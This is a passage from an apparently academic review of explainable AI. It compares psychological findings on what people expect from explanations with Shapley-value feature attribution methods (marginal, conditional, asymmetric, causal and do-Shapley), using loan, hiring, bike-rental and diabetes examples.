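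That could be sensible, because having one disease is usually more likely than having two. In a second experiment with 144 students, Lombrozo therefore stated how many aliens had each disease. Fewer people chose the single disease as it became less likely, but more than a third still chose the single disease even when the pair was ten times as likely. As a group, their choices matched those of someone who weighs the evidence correctly but starts by assuming that the simple explanation is about four times as likely as the complex one.

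In a third experiment, participants saw individual aliens instead of totals and then estimated how common each disease was. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, people who still chose the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it. Those who chose the pair estimated 8%, which was close to the truth. Lombrozo concludes that people's choice of explanation had probably distorted their memory of the evidence.

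The preference shrank when the arithmetic became easier. With the odds at 2 to 3 against the single disease, 61% of participants chose it if they had to work out how often the other two occurred together, and 17% if they were given the figure. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one made much less difference, and 46% still chose the single disease. So people use probabilities to choose between explanations, especially when they don't have to calculate them. Miller's third finding, however, mainly concerns whether a probability can itself serve as the explanation.

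In *Inside Ockham's razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2024) traced part of the preference for simpler explanations to people ignoring absent causes. For example, if faults A, B and C each occur independently in 80% of old clocks, a clock's problems might be explained by A alone or by B and C together. When people consider only the faults each explanation names, A has a probability of 80% and the pair 64%. When the absent faults are included, A without B or C has a probability of 3.2%, and B and C without A 12.8%. In three studies with 982 participants, they found that people tended to ignore the absent faults even when the explanations explicitly mentioned them, though less so when a fault had to be absent for the problem to occur. This matters for credit decisions because applicants are often refused for something they lack.

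Other experiments found the opposite preference. Zemla, Sloman and colleagues collected real explanations, many from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple accounts of difficult subjects, and concluded that people prefer complex explanations, as quoted in Improbable Research's *People's preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017). *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, helps reconcile the results. The preference for simplicity was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, as in the alien stories. It was modest when one cause competed with two that jointly produced a single effect, and in a third structure people preferred the complex explanation. A refusal is a single effect, so the alien experiments probably overstate how much an applicant would want a single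 reason.

### Explanation as conversation

Hilton describes explanation as a conversation that aims to close a gap in the listener's knowledge. He expects explainers to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which Miller paraphrases roughly as saying only what you believe, saying as much as necessary and no more, keeping to what is relevant, and saying it clearly. An explainer should therefore leave out causes the listener already knows.

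Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, a boy charged with assault after a school fight. Participants explained the assault to a partner they believed already knew about George himself, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. They tended to pick an abnormal factor that the partner hadn't heard about. By the same rule, a loan officer talking to applicant B would skip his steady job, since he knows about it and it didn't count against him, whereas a SHAP chart includes the job no matter who is reading.

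Including too much in an explanation can also mislead people. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David. Some learned only how many hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Others also read irrelevant facts about him and made less extreme predictions, higher when he studied 3 hours and lower when he studied 31. They apparently assumed that the facts were mentioned because they mattered. In a follow-up experiment, participants who learned that the facts had been picked at random did not show the effect. Most charts include a feature because it is in the model, but an applicant who reads the chart as part of a conversation may assume that someone chose to show her that feature.

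People also expect an explanation to answer the question they asked, and statistics often don't. In Miller's example, a student asks why she got 50% on an exam, and the teacher replies that most students got about 50%. She would learn more from hearing why most students did badly, and even more from hearing what was wrong with her own answers. This part of Miller's third finding rests more on such examples than on experiments, but the examples are persuasive. Telling a loan applicant that "applicants like you often default" has the same weakness as the teacher's reply.

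### Reasons and causes

People explain what someone did on purpose differently from what merely happened to them. It sounds natural to ask for a woman's reasons for choosing a book, but odd to ask for a man's reasons for falling; we would ask what caused the fall. Bertram Malle, a psychologist, built a theory of everyday explanation on this distinction. According to Miller, Malle holds that people explain unintentional behaviour by plain causes and intentional behaviour in three ways. They can give the person's reasons (the beliefs and desires behind the act), describe the background to those reasons, such as upbringing or personality, or say what enabled the act to succeed, such as skill.

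A loan officer who refuses an application has reasons, but it is less clear whether people would look for reasons in a scoring model too. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving around described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. De Graaf and Malle argue that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect them to explain themselves as people do. The argument is more convincing for a robot that moves around a room than for a model that returns a number. If it applies to lending, some applicants who ask "why" want to know what the bank was trying to achieve, which a list of input contributions doesn't show.

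Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, studied which beliefs people mention when they describe someone's behaviour. They showed 41 people animations of a character looking for keys in boxes to reach a treasure. After each one, participants ranked three statements about the character's beliefs by how naturally they would use them to describe what it was thinking. The researchers then tried to predict the average rankings from each statement's accuracy (the probability that it was true), informativity (how much a listener who could see the scene would learn from it) and causal relevance. They measured causal relevance by how far the belief was necessary and sufficient for the character's moves, weighted by how normal the belief was, in a formula similar to the one from Icard and colleagues.

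People's rankings of explanations correlated more strongly with causal relevance (0.81) than with informativity (0.43) or accuracy (0.36). For example, if a character walks to box 1, people prefer "she thinks there is a blue key in box 1" to "she believes box 2 is empty", even when the second statement is almost certainly true.

Ying and colleagues deliberately chose statements that were all plausible, because they expected people to reject false ones. This left less for accuracy to predict, so the result doesn't show that people care little about truth. Accuracy and informativity together reached a correlation of 0.68 and often gave the highest score to the same statement as causal relevance did. But adding them to causal relevance raised its correlation only to 0.82, so people seem to choose among plausible statements mainly by what made a difference to the action.

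### What people ask of machines

Almost all of these experiments concern people, physical objects or invented diseases. Participants usually knew all the causes involved and had nothing at stake. An applicant refused by a bank doesn't know the model's rule, has lost something, and may want to dispute the decision or try again. The experiments show what kinds of explanation people are used to getting from each other. That is a reasonable guide to what they will expect from a bank, but the experiments didn't test those expectations.

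One of the few experiments in Miller's review that used a working model complicates his second finding. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in accuracy and in how many of the actual causes they covered. Accurate explanations that covered all the causes gave people the best understanding of the system, but took more effort to read. People least liked explanations that were accurate but left causes out, and asked for more clarification when they got them. Someone who will use a system repeatedly may therefore want more causes than the one or two that would satisfy a person asking about a single event.

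Contrastive explanations did not do best in an early test with software either. In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with different kinds of explanation, then tested how well they understood it. People understood the system better when told why it had done something than when told why it had not done something else. This suggests that stating the contrast does not guarantee a clearer answer, though people may still have a contrast in mind when they ask why.

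In 2020, Liao and colleagues published the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions users might ask about an AI system, developed with the help of interviews with 20 designers. Besides "why" and "why not", its questions cover how the system works overall, what data it learned from, how often it is wrong, what it would do if an input changed, and what would have to change to get a different result. Because the interviews were with designers, the list shows what designers expected users to ask or had heard them ask, and it doesn't establish which question a refused applicant would ask first.

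## The view that attributions give the causes of a model's output

Several researchers argue that feature attributions already give people the causal, contrastive answers they want, provided that whoever computes them fills in missing features with a marginal value function and picks reference cases that match the question. In this view, the attributions give the causes of the model's output. They can show why a model gave an applicant a score of 40, but not why people with low incomes default on loans.

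### Entries on a form

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the program. The two normally match, but if a clerk types an income of 3,000 instead of 30,000, the model uses 3,000. The output depends only on the entered values, so these are its causes. They admit that this distinction seems trivial, but it determines which value function to use.

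Changing an entry is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it leaves the other entries alone. To find the effect of fixing some entries, keep them at the applicant's values and draw the others from their usual distribution:

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Here f is the model, S is the set of fixed entries and R is the rest. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The entries in R stay correlated with each other but not with those in S, because typing a different income into a form doesn't change the job history on it.

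Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. Estimating effects in the world does require such assumptions. For example, to estimate how owning a home affects repayment, a lender has to know that income affects both. But Janzing's argument is about effects on the model's output, so he assumes only that the inputs cause the output, which anyone who can run the program can check.

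*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) used the same idea to look for discrimination. Its example is a hypothetical moving company whose hiring software receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. The software approves 20% of women. When an analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same. Randomizing the lifting entry instead raises that number. The software therefore rejects women because of their lifting ability, not their gender, and the company may be able to defend this as a necessity of the job.

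Datta and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict people's incomes from census data, with and without gender as an input. Removing gender hardly changed the correlation between gender and the predictions, which fell from 0.218 to 0.215 for one type of classifier. Gender's influence, which they measured by random replacement, fell from 0.036 to exactly 0.

Many people in their census data are also in applicant A's position. For more than half of 19,537 people, replacing a single entry never changed the classification. Datta and colleagues therefore replaced entries in groups and used the Shapley value to combine the effects.

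One person in the data, called Mr X, had capital gains of over $14,000, but the classifier put him in the low-income group. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 belong in that group, so he might have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin was the reason. The attributions showed that his marital status, his place in the household and his education counted most against him. Lewis would accept this as explanatory information because it gives causes and is relevant to a cause that Mr X had reason to suspect.

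### Inputs the model ignores

An example from Janzing and colleagues shows why the value function matters. A model has two binary inputs, X1 and X2, and outputs X1. In the data, X2 always equals X1, and both are 1 in half the cases. For a case where both are 1, the output is 1 and the mean output is 1/2, so the attributions must add up to the difference, 1/2.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
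| Nothing known or fixed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only X1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only X2 = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to X1** | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **Attribution to X2** | 1/4 | 0 |

The results differ because of the third row. Someone who learns that X2 is 1 can infer that X1 is 1 too, and so predict an output of 1. But setting X2 to 1 has no effect on the output. The conditional value function therefore gives X2 half the credit, even though the model never uses it.

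This seems to break the dummy axiom, which says that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the payoffs of the groups in the game, not to the model. In the conditional game, X2 does add something because it reveals X1.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how this could mislead an auditor. In their version of the moving company, the software hires every man and rejects every woman, regardless of lifting ability. Nine in ten applicants are men, and everyone who lifts well is a man. A man who lifts well scores 1, which is 0.10 above the mean of 0.9. The conditional function attributes 0.05 of that difference to gender and 0.05 to lifting ability, so a model that uses only gender appears to base half its decision on lifting ability. The marginal function attributes the full 0.10 to gender.

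Janzing and colleagues think Lundberg and Lee's marginal shortcut was right and their conditional definition was wrong. They wrote partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional values more accurately. SHAP's developers have since changed its method for tree models accordingly.

### Choosing whom to compare with

A marginal value function makes attributions causal, but it doesn't determine what the prediction is contrasted with. With SHAP's usual baseline, the attributions explain why a case got its score rather than the average. Kumar and colleagues object that there may be no case with the average outcome, so nobody who understands the situation would expect it. In the loan model, for example, every applicant scores either 40 or 80, so nobody scores the mean of 50. The mean is also below the cut-off of 60, so a refused applicant who asks why the bank didn't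 approve her learns why her score is lower than another failing score.

Merrick and Taly agree that the contrast matters, and argue that the person asking should choose it. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A− rather than with every essay submitted. Datta and colleagues had briefly proposed the same for comparing two people. To explain person A's classification "as opposed to person B", they would replace A's entries with B's instead of with random values.

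The usual SHAP chart turns out to be an average of many such comparisons. Merrick and Taly prove that, with a marginal value function, the attributions relative to a group of reference cases are the average of the attributions relative to each case in the group. The proof relies on additivity, the axiom that Kumar and colleagues doubt and that Datta and colleagues think makes little intuitive sense for explanations. Here it has a use, because it lets us take the loan chart apart. There are four kinds of people to compare with, each a quarter of the population:

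| Compared with someone who has | Their score | A: income, job | B: income, job |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income and steady job | 80 | −20, −20 | −40, 0 |
| High income only | 40 | 0, 0 | −20, +20 |
| Steady job only | 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Neither | 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average of the four | 50 | −5, −5 | −15, +5 |

The bottom row is the original chart. B's +5 for a steady job comes entirely from comparing B with people who have a high income but no steady job. The bank refused them too, so this comparison doesn't help explain why it refused B's loan rather than approving it.

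The answer to that question is in the top row. For B, income gets all of the −40, which agrees with Lipton's difference condition. For A, each feature gets −20, and this equal split comes from the Shapley value rather than from any theory of contrast. But both charts now explain the gap between the applicant's score and an approved one.

Merrick and Taly tried this on data from Lending Club, an online lender. Their model estimated the risk of default. For one high-income borrower the estimate was 0.28, which was too high for approval. The average was 0.14 for all applications and 0.05 for accepted ones.

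| | Compared with all | Compared with accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Three of these features seem to have played no part in the comparison with all applications, but they account for 0.07 of the 0.23 gap in the comparison with accepted ones. The main reason is the same in both columns, so a borrower who read only the longest bar would have learned the same thing from either comparison.

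Even with a chosen reference group, attributions are averaged over its cases, and the average can hide large effects that cancel out. In a model of hourly bike rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of day contributed only 3 rentals on average to a prediction of 210. Yet it was the most important feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons, because it raised the prediction relative to some reference cases and lowered it relative to others, and these effects largely cancelled out. With a sample of 100 reference cases, the 95% confidence interval for that average ran from −36 to 15, and the SHAP software of the time warned users who supplied more than 100. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the attributions before trusting the average, or sorting the reference cases into groups that give similar attributions.

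The population also affects how much credit each feature gets. Suppose the moving company's software hires only men who lift well. When a man who lifts well is compared with all applicants, his gender gets a credit of 0.05 and his lifting 0.45, because most applicants are men and only half lift well. Merrick and Taly regard this as an artefact of the data, since the model treats the two inputs alike. Janzing and colleagues defend a similar result in a model that adds two inputs, arguing that the value further from its mean does more to explain why the output is far from its mean. This argument fits the experiments in which people gave more credit to the rarer of two causes when an outcome needed both. It is less useful to someone checking for discrimination, who needs to know whether the software requires applicants to be men, regardless of how many of them are.

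### Inputs that never occur

The marginal value function ignores the correlations between fixed and missing features, so it often runs the model on combinations that don't exist. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. If the first two are 2 and 3, the third must be 6, but the marginal function combines them with products from other data points, such as −1. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's output on them may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues conclude that fixing some features in this way is "inherently misleading".

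*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If the attribution method blacks out pixels to represent missing features, the explanation for a real picture of a dog will partly reflect how the classifier treats black pixels. More generally, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model can match the true function on all realistic inputs and still have very different Shapley values, because the two differ on unrealistic inputs. This dependence on unrealistic inputs also lets people manipulate explanations.

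Defenders of the causal view can partly answer this objection. The model would return those outputs if someone entered those values, so the attributions are accurate about the program. A combination can also be possible even if it is missing from the data. No woman in the moving company's data lifts well, but an auditor still wants to know whether the software would reject a woman who did, and has to run it on a case outside the data to find out. If the software hires only men who lift well, comparing a man and a woman who both lift well attributes the whole difference in output, which is 1, to gender.

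*Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) shows that realistic inputs are sometimes not enough to answer a causal question. It describes three classifiers that use age and income differently but make nearly identical predictions on the data. One can tell them apart only by holding age fixed and varying income. But the paper also shows that even if a model behaves well on realistic inputs, a feature can appear to have any amount of influence on inputs far enough outside them.

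The reply works for the woman who lifts well, because her case could occur, but not for the wrong product, which never could and so does little to explain why the model scored a real person as it did. Choosing similar reference cases reduces the problem, but a mixture of two real applications can still be impossible. For example, combining an applicant aged 60 who has 35 years in her job with one aged 22 who has one year can produce a 22-year-old with 35 years' service. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that keeps the interventions but restricts them to realistic inputs.

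### The case for conditional values

A conditional value function avoids impossible inputs by filling in missing features with values from cases that share the known ones. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), Aas, Jullum and Løland warn that treating correlated features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model. They extend Kernel SHAP to handle the correlations, aiming to compute SHAP as Lundberg and Lee had defined it. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) offers two more ways to compute conditional values, one that learns to fill in missing features realistically and one that learns the value function directly. It concludes that its experiments are compelling evidence against using unrealistic inputs.

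The experiments on either side can't settle the matter, because each side measures accuracy against its own definition. Aas and colleagues show that their estimates come closer to the "true" Shapley values, which they define as the conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with linear models of smartphone sensor data and found that marginal values came closer to the correct attributions, which they defined as each feature's weight times its distance from the mean. The marginal function gives exactly this product for a linear model.

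The copied-feature example shows what the two sides disagree about. Since X2 always equals X1, a model that outputs X1 makes the same predictions as one that outputs X2 or the average of the two. When both inputs are 1, the marginal attributions to X1 and X2 are 1/2 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 1/2 for the second, and 1/4 each for the third. The conditional attributions are 1/4 each for all three. Someone who cares only about predictions for realistic cases may see no reason to tell these models apart, but a court might see a very good reason to do so if X1 is gender and X2 is lifting ability.

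*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) therefore argues that neither function is right in general, and that the choice depends on the application. Attributions that are true to the model show what it computes, while those that are true to the data show which features carry information about its output. An auditor may want the second kind. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, where a lender avoids certain neighbourhoods and thereby certain ethnic groups. If a model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, the marginal attribution for ethnicity is zero, but a conditional attribution could reveal the connection. In the moving company's case, however, conditional attributions conceal open discrimination because they share credit among related features.

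The marginal function seems the better choice for an applicant who asks what the bank's model did with her application. Conditional attributions can give credit to an entry that the model never uses, which would give her a false cause. They also lack a fixed contrast, because the comparison group changes from step to step. Once the method takes her low income as known, it compares her only with other people on low incomes.

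Conditional attributions can also change when the predictions stay the same. Kumar and colleagues add a redundant copy of one feature to a model. In the loan example, suppose the form records job stability in two fields that always agree. With only one job field, income came before it in half of the orders and after it in the other half. With two, income comes before both in a third of the orders and after at least one of them in two thirds. The weights on income's two possible contributions therefore change from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3.

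For applicant A, income lowers the expected score by 10 if it comes first and has no effect otherwise. Its attribution therefore shrinks from −5 to −3.3, and each job field also gets −3.3. Two thirds of A's shortfall is now attributed to the job, up from half, although no applicant's score has changed. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits could reach different figures for effectively the same model, depending on which features the auditors count.

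The marginal function solves this problem only if the model ignores the extra field, which then gets zero and leaves the other two attributions at −5. If the model requires both fields to show a steady job, the marginal attributions for A are also −3.3 each. The model then does have three inputs that can each cause a refusal, but an applicant would hardly count the bank's duplicate record as a third reason for hers.

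Conditional values are also harder to compute, because they require estimating a separate distribution from the data for every group of known features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) estimated both conditional and marginal values from the same simulated data, for a measure of importance across a whole dataset. For two closely correlated features, the confidence intervals around the conditional values contained the true value only 77% and 70% of the time, compared with at least 90% for the marginal values. The conditional estimates still reliably detected that both features mattered, but their intervals overstated how precise they were.

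### When retraining changes the reasons

If the bank retrains its model in the copied-feature example, chance may decide whether the new model uses X1 or X2. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated like this, no ranking of them by importance can always match the model at hand, stay the same when the model is retrained, and also decide which of any two features matters more.

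Caraker and colleagues give a short proof, which they have checked by computer. It assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. Any fixed ranking that puts one feature ahead of the other must then be wrong about one of the models. They argue that ordinary training methods meet this assumption whenever features are correlated and play symmetrical roles. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable attributions in 68%.

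Their main illustration is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. If a bank trains it 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half, so the main reason a borrower hears could depend on the seed. Their own figures for lending suggest that this is close to the worst case. When the two features had a correlation of 0.9, 28% of the reasons for refusal changed between models. At correlations between 0.5 and 0.7 none did, because one feature was clearly more important than the other.

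Conditional values don't necessarily help. Caraker and colleagues extend their proof to conditional values for features with equal effects and symmetrical causal roles. Exact copies are an exception because they always get equal conditional values, so there is no order to reverse. The accompanying experiments used the "interventional" mode of the SHAP software, which is a marginal method, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't definitively test conditional attribution.

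Someone who holds the causal view can accept all of this. Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model, and the bank used one particular model to refuse the applicant. On the causal view, a retrained model with different attributions would have refused her for a different reason. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting features as tied when the data can't separate them, so the applicant would be told that income and the debt ratio were jointly the main factors. She would get the same answer whatever the seed, but it would describe what models trained on the bank's data tend to do, and the model that refused her may have used mostly her income.

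## The view that attributions must include causes in the world

The causal view traces the score back only as far as the entries on the form. An applicant who learns that her income lowered her score may then ask why her income is low, and the answer could be that she has no steady job. In Lewis's terms, the entries are only the last stage of the refusal's causal history. Some researchers therefore argue that an attribution should reflect how the features affect one another in the world, so that a steady job gets credit for its effect on the score through income.

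In *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, Basu (2020) distinguishes the question of why a model predicted that a person has lung cancer from the question of what caused the model to predict it. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke, and a model predicts cancer from smoking alone. With a marginal value function, the gene's attribution is zero because the model never uses it. That is a reasonable answer to the "why" question if we only want to know what the model responds to. But the gene helped cause the prediction, since it affected whether the person smoked.

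Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, make a similar complaint, using a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. as their example. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal attributions for the two days were almost the same and relied almost entirely on temperature, even though 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. They cite norm theory to argue that a natural explanation would judge the temperature against what is normal for the season. They didn't test this on users but call for studies to check it.

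### Putting causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, bring in causal knowledge by changing which orders count. Ordinary Shapley values weight every order equally, whereas Frye and colleagues give each order π its own weight:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

The weights sum to 1, and P is again the group that comes before i. Any order that puts an effect before its known cause gets a weight of zero, and the remaining orders share the weight equally. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about the features that follow it, and each effect only for what it adds. The method keeps completeness, additivity and the dummy axiom, but gives up symmetry. Frye and colleagues think symmetry is too strict, because it forces two features with identical information to share the credit even when one is known to cause the other.

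The method doesn't require a full causal graph. If a lender knows only that age comes before education, it can exclude the orders that put education before age. With no causal knowledge at all, the result is the ordinary Shapley value. Frye and colleagues also describe the opposite choice, which puts effects first and so favours the causes closest to the prediction.

"Asymmetric Shapley values" tests its method on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The only causal assumption was that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Across the dataset, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn predict income. Sex accounted for roughly 3% of accuracy. That is a lot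 for one feature, since the model was right 85% of the time and always guessing the larger income group would be right 76% of the time.

However, Frye and colleagues use a conditional value function, so the credit still measures what a feature reveals about the model's output. They order features so that causes come first, but a feature that only shares a hidden cause with another can still get credit for that other feature's effect.

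### Setting features in the world

Heskes and colleagues change the value function instead and leave all the orders in place:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues started from the same expression, but applied the intervention to the entries on the form, where changing one entry doesn't change the others. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the features themselves, so changing a feature also changes whatever it affects in the world. For example, setting the season to winter lowers the expected temperature, but setting the temperature doesn't change the season. Heskes and colleagues call the resulting values causal Shapley values, because much of the literature already uses "interventional" for the marginal kind.

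The copied-feature example shows how much depends on the causal graph. The model outputs X1, X2 always equals X1, and both are 1, so the attributions have to divide 1/2. The table compares three explanations of why the features match:

| | Causal: X1, X2 | Asymmetric: X1, X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| X2 causes X1 | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

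The model, the data and the prediction are the same in every row. If X1 causes X2, setting X2 to 1 has no effect on X1 or the output, so X2 gets no attribution. If X2 causes X1, setting X2 to 1 also sets X1 to 1 and raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. In that case, whichever feature comes first gets the whole 1/2. The causal version averages the two orders, while the asymmetric version uses only the order that starts with X2, and so gives nothing to X1, the only feature the model uses.

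Heskes and colleagues also split each attribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the expected prediction when a feature takes its actual value and the distribution of the missing features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. A feature that the model ignores can have only an indirect effect, so marginal attributions, which contain only direct effects, give it zero.

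A simplified bike model makes the split concrete. Suppose the model predicts 100 more rentals for every extra degree and ignores the season, winter days average 10 degrees below the yearly mean, and one winter day is only 3 degrees below it. The prediction for that day is 300 rentals below average, which the methods divide as follows:

| | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −300 |
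| Causal | −500 | +200 |
| Asymmetric | −1,000 | +700 |

The marginal attributions attribute the model's output to the cold. The other two attribute it to winter and count the day's mildness for the time of year in the opposite direction, which is closer to how people talk about the weather. All of the season's contribution is indirect.

The same methods disagree about the refused applicants once the features in the loan model are related. Suppose half the population has a steady job, and a steady job raises the chance of a high income from 20% to 80%. Two fifths of people then have both, so the mean score is 56, and A and B, who each score 40, are 16 points below it:

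| | A: income, job | B: income, job |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −8, −8 | −18, +2 |
| Causal | −8, −8 | −24, +8 |
| Asymmetric | 0, −16 | −32, +16 |

B has a steady job but a low income, which is unusual in this population, so both bars are longer in the causal attributions. A has a low income and no steady job, and the asymmetric version attributes the whole shortfall to the lack of a steady job. A's income bar disappears, even though the model would have refused A for a low income alone.

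### Explaining the outcome instead of the prediction

Causal Shapley values still explain a model's prediction. A company that wants to keep its customers has a different problem, because nobody has a program that computes whether a customer will stay. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, use the example of a video streaming service that records sales calls, discounts, reported bugs and other factors, and wants to know how much each contributes to keeping customers. Their do-Shapley values replace the model's output f(X) with the real outcome Y:

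v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

In the earlier home-ownership example, income affects both home ownership and repayment, 70% of people repay, and 90% of those with a high income do. For a home owner with a high income, do-Shapley values give income the whole increase of 0.20 and home ownership zero, because giving people houses doesn't make them repay. Suppose a lender's model uses only home ownership and predicts a repayment chance of 0.82 for owners and 0.58 for everyone else. Causal Shapley values for that prediction give home ownership 0.084 and income 0.036, so most of the credit goes to a feature that has no effect on repayment.

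Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only measure that meets four conditions. The contributions must add up to the total effect, a variable with no causal effect must get zero, and variables with equal causal power must get equal contributions. Finally, the sum of the contributions in any group of variables must approximate the group's effect, minimising a weighted sum of squared errors over all groups.

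These attributions are hard to estimate. A bank can run its model on any input, but it can't set its customers' incomes, so it has to infer the effects of interventions from ordinary records and a causal graph. Hidden common causes can make this impossible. Jung and colleagues show that it is possible when no variable is linked through hidden causes to something it directly affects. The method in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) needs the graph but not the equations behind it, and it works with hidden common causes as long as the data determine every effect.

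That condition used to be laborious to check, because every group of features has its own effect and a single failure invalidated the whole calculation. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, prove that checking the effect of each variable separately is enough. They also shorten the calculation, because many interventions are redundant. If job history affects repayment only through income, setting both has the same effect as setting income alone. Grouping equivalent interventions gives exact values with far fewer computations when the graph has few arrows, though in the worst case every group of features still needs its own computation.

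Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, take the separation between prediction and outcome as their starting point. Their Causal Attribution Score explains an effect on the outcome:

E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x]

The joint effect of a set of actions is the expected difference in the outcome, for a person with features x, between taking those actions and taking none. Someone must first specify the actions. The Shapley formula then divides the joint effect among them, and each action's score is its contribution as a percentage of the sum of all contributions, ignoring signs. If two actions contribute +6 and −2, they score 75% and 25%.

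Georgiades and Varnava tested the score on simulated people for whom they knew the outcome of every combination of three actions. The score's average error in an action's share was 0.107, compared with 0.173 when they measured each action on its own and 0.213 when they used the same average effects for everyone. The practical gain was smaller, since the score identified the most important action 80% of the time, compared with 78% and 76% for the simpler methods. The score had no advantage when the actions didn't interact.

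A variant used on real data ranks features by how much they change the size of an effect. In a survey of 9,915 Americans, having an individual retirement account was the second most important feature for predicting a person's financial assets, but only the seventh for explaining how much eligibility for a workplace pension plan raised those assets. In a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for prediction but 2nd for explaining the bonus's effect.

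These shifts confirm that predicting an outcome and explaining an effect are different tasks, but they can't show that the new rankings are right, because nobody knows the true effects. The estimates were also unstable. For a typical person in the Pennsylvania data, the bonus's estimated effect on the logarithm of time out of work was −0.075 in the run that Georgiades and Varnava explained, but averaged −0.155 over five reruns. The variant applies SHAP to a model of the effect, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed a feature.

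### The harmless breakfast

All of these methods expect causes to run from the features to the outcome. In medicine they often run the other way, because a test result is an effect of the disease. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that ordinary Shapley values can then be badly misleading. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading G depends on the carbohydrates eaten, C, and on whether the patient has diabetes, Y, which is 1 for 15% of patients and 0 for the rest:

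G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

When Martin and Haufe computed Shapley values for predicting diabetes from a glucose reading (G) and the carbohydrates in breakfast (C), large breakfasts got negative values, although eating one large breakfast doesn't make diabetes less likely. The negative values arise from what statisticians call collider bias, which occurs here because breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose. In their formula, someone with a reading of 130 has about a 99% chance of diabetes after a light breakfast (C = 20), but less than a 0.1% chance after a heavy one (C = 100), since the heavy breakfast already explains the high reading. Breakfast and diabetes are therefore negatively related among people with the same reading, although they are unrelated in the population.

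Martin and Haufe's remedy treats the feature under study differently from the others. It observes that feature but sets the rest, so its contribution to a group S is

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and the usual Shapley weights average these contributions. Setting the glucose reading cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so it no longer creates a relation between them, and breakfast gets zero. Glucose keeps its positive value. Knowing what the patient ate still makes the reading more informative, but glucose gets the credit for that.

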